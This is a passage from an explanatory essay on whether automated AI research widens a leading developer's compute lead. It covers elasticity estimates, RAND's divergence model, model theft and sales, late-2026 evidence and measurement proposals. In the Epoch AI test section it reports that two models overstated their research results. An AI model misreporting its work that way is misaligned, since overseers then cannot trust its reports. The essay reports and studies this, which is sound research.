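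If labor can replace experiments, the leader can use its chips to run AI researchers, and ten times the chips will run ten times as many. But a follower with a tenth of the chips could run the same number if its software were ten times as efficient. A small head start in automating research could then grow into a large lead, and a smaller developer that automated first might overtake the biggest spender.

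If experiments limit progress, a software explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI. Without an explosion, a compute lead would keep roughly its ordinary value. But if a developer had ten times as many chips as its follower and used them to train models with ten times the compute, it could run no more experiments at the scale of its own frontier models than the follower could at the scale of its own.

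Davidson and Houlden's forecasts assume an elasticity of exactly 1, between the two estimates. If the second estimate is right, the forecasts are probably too high. Forethought responds that AI researchers could find ways around the shortage. They could design experiments better, stop failing ones early, and predict the results of large runs from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A developer with a 30-fold gain could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

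These are plausible ways to ease the bottleneck, but AI researchers limited to small experiments could miss methods like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

### RAND's model of permanent divergence

A lead can also reinforce itself in ways other than faster research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, models two competing economies to examine when the gap between them closes and when it keeps growing. The model tracks how the leader and the follower differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have.

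Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. When chips are plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended,

yearly change in x = a × x + β × z

yearly change in z = ρ × x + b × z

Here a and b are negative if each gap tends to close by itself, for example because the follower imitates the leader. β measures how much an economy's use of AI improves that AI, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI widen its use. The gaps close if a + b is below zero and a × b is greater than β × ρ, and they grow otherwise.

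If a and b are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. If AI improves itself, a is positive, and since b is always negative in the model, the product is negative and even a small lead grows. With β and ρ at 0.1, the feedback is only 0.01, and the gaps close by about 10 percent a year. With both at 0.9, the feedback is 0.81, and the gaps on the logarithmic scale roughly double every year, even though imitation is just as strong.

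A shortage of hardware slows the leader's use of AI, but the follower may still not catch up. The leader can spend its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from that use. This is a national version of the loop in which revenue pays for more chips. If c is the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself, and μ is how strongly extra income widens it, the lead can grow when β × μ is greater than a × (c + μ). With a and c at −0.2, μ at 0.1 and β at 0.9, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the lead can grow.

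Sytsma ran the model with thousands of random combinations of these values. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed, because that depends on the feedback rather than the size of the initial lead.

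Self-improving AI was present in 96 percent of the extreme cases. Sytsma's summary for general readers, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years for these cases to reach the hundredfold gap, though some took only three. The cases without self-improvement took about 14.5 years. A strong effort to slow the leader's research and hardware growth, begun once its income was five times the follower's, prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI but in only 12 percent of the cases with it.

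Sytsma drew the value of *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 62 percent of the draws assumed self-improving AI from the start. The share of runs that diverge depends on that choice of range and is not a forecast. The upper end of the range comes from Eth and Davidson's estimates, combined with an assumption that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself, so RAND's results are not independent support for the Forethought view.

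The equations also keep every rate constant, however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, some gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead become very large but stay finite. The model leaves out alliances and military power, and assumes that AI can replace all human labor. Its condition for divergence is useful because it shows that imitation can be quite strong and still fail to close a gap.

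### Theft, copying and the choice to sell

A follower that steals the leader's model gets years of accelerated progress in one step. Theft might also become easier as AI improves, because the follower could use its own AI to break into the leader's computers. The leader would have better AI for defense, but the follower would need to succeed only once. After a theft, the leader would still have more chips and could run more AI researchers, but its advantage would again be close to the ratio of its compute to the follower's.

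If AI made research ten times faster, a method that takes six months to copy would be five years of ordinary progress out of date by the time followers had copied it. Copying would therefore help followers less, unless they had AI that could also copy ten times as fast.

Whitfill argues that a follower could catch up without stealing anything. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, then sells access to GPT-8. A follower could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop the earlier models. It could even take the lead while spending far less on research. Leaders can forbid customers to use a model this way, but it isn't clear how they would enforce the ban, since the work may look like ordinary programming.

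The leader could keep GPT-8 for its own research and sell weaker models, narrow tools or finished products instead. It might want to do this anyway if its chips were more valuable for research than for serving customers. But it would lose revenue by holding the model back, and doing so would be hard to sustain once a competitor had a similar one.

Leaders therefore have to choose between income and secrecy. A short intelligence explosion makes secrecy more attractive, because the leader gives up only a few months of sales. If the acceleration takes years or needs new data centers, the leader will probably have to keep selling, and followers will be able to rent AI systems that are good at research.

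### What AI had done for AI research by late 2026

AI already does much of the work at the leading companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI gave its model only a loosely specified prompt for the later stages of training another model. It also reports Anthropic's claim that humans make fewer than 10% of the decisions about the direction of work done with Claude. Anthropic added that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise put all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

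Having AI do a large share of research work doesn't necessarily speed up progress. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, but only some observers took this as a sign that full automation was coming. In October, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

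Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic a month later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements may be true, because AI could be doing a lot of useful work while the problems get harder at about the same rate. Progress would then have slowed without it. But Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview, and a lab can release models faster by splitting the same progress among more of them, so the October figures are better evidence about the pace of progress.

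Tests of AI's ability to do research independently also found large gaps. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the human method, did better but still fell short.

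Kirgis and colleagues ran a different kind of test in July for CRUX, a Princeton project that evaluates AI agents. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, then asked those researchers to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. Another model with different supporting software failed in similar ways. According to MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the team recorded its predictions before the runs, which makes the results harder to explain away.

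The tests covered only two research questions and one training method, and a test's setup can hide what a model can do. MINT reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of ARC puzzles rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the testers stopped discarding its earlier reasoning after every action. Still, the results fit Google DeepMind's October report well. AI could do most of the engineering, but humans still had to choose good questions and recognize weak results. That is useful to a leading developer, but it is far from the full automation that the Forethought forecasts assume.

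### Measuring the effect on a lead

Ordinary benchmarks measure what a model can do, not whether it speeds up its developer's research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, therefore propose tracking how much of their AI research companies have automated and how this affects progress. For a compute lead, the most important figure is how quickly a company's software improves for each unit of research compute. A rise in this rate would be good evidence of acceleration, but the share of code that AI writes could approach 100 percent without one.

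A developer could test whether compute is a bottleneck by giving some research teams ten times as much AI labor as others, with the same compute for experiments. It could then compare how much each team improved the same model. If compute and labor are weighted equally, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate implies that the extra labor would raise research effort 4.6-fold, and their second implies no increase. The experiment should run for months and include tests at large scale.

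Outsiders would also need to compare the leader's best internal model with its followers' best model. If progress became three times as fast and followers stayed six months behind, the gap in capability would triple, which would support the argument for a widening lead. If their lag fell to two months, followers would be speeding up too. Outsiders can't use public releases to distinguish these cases when leaders hold models back. Forethought recommends that companies disclose their rate of software progress to trusted third parties, who could then notice an acceleration before the leader released anything.
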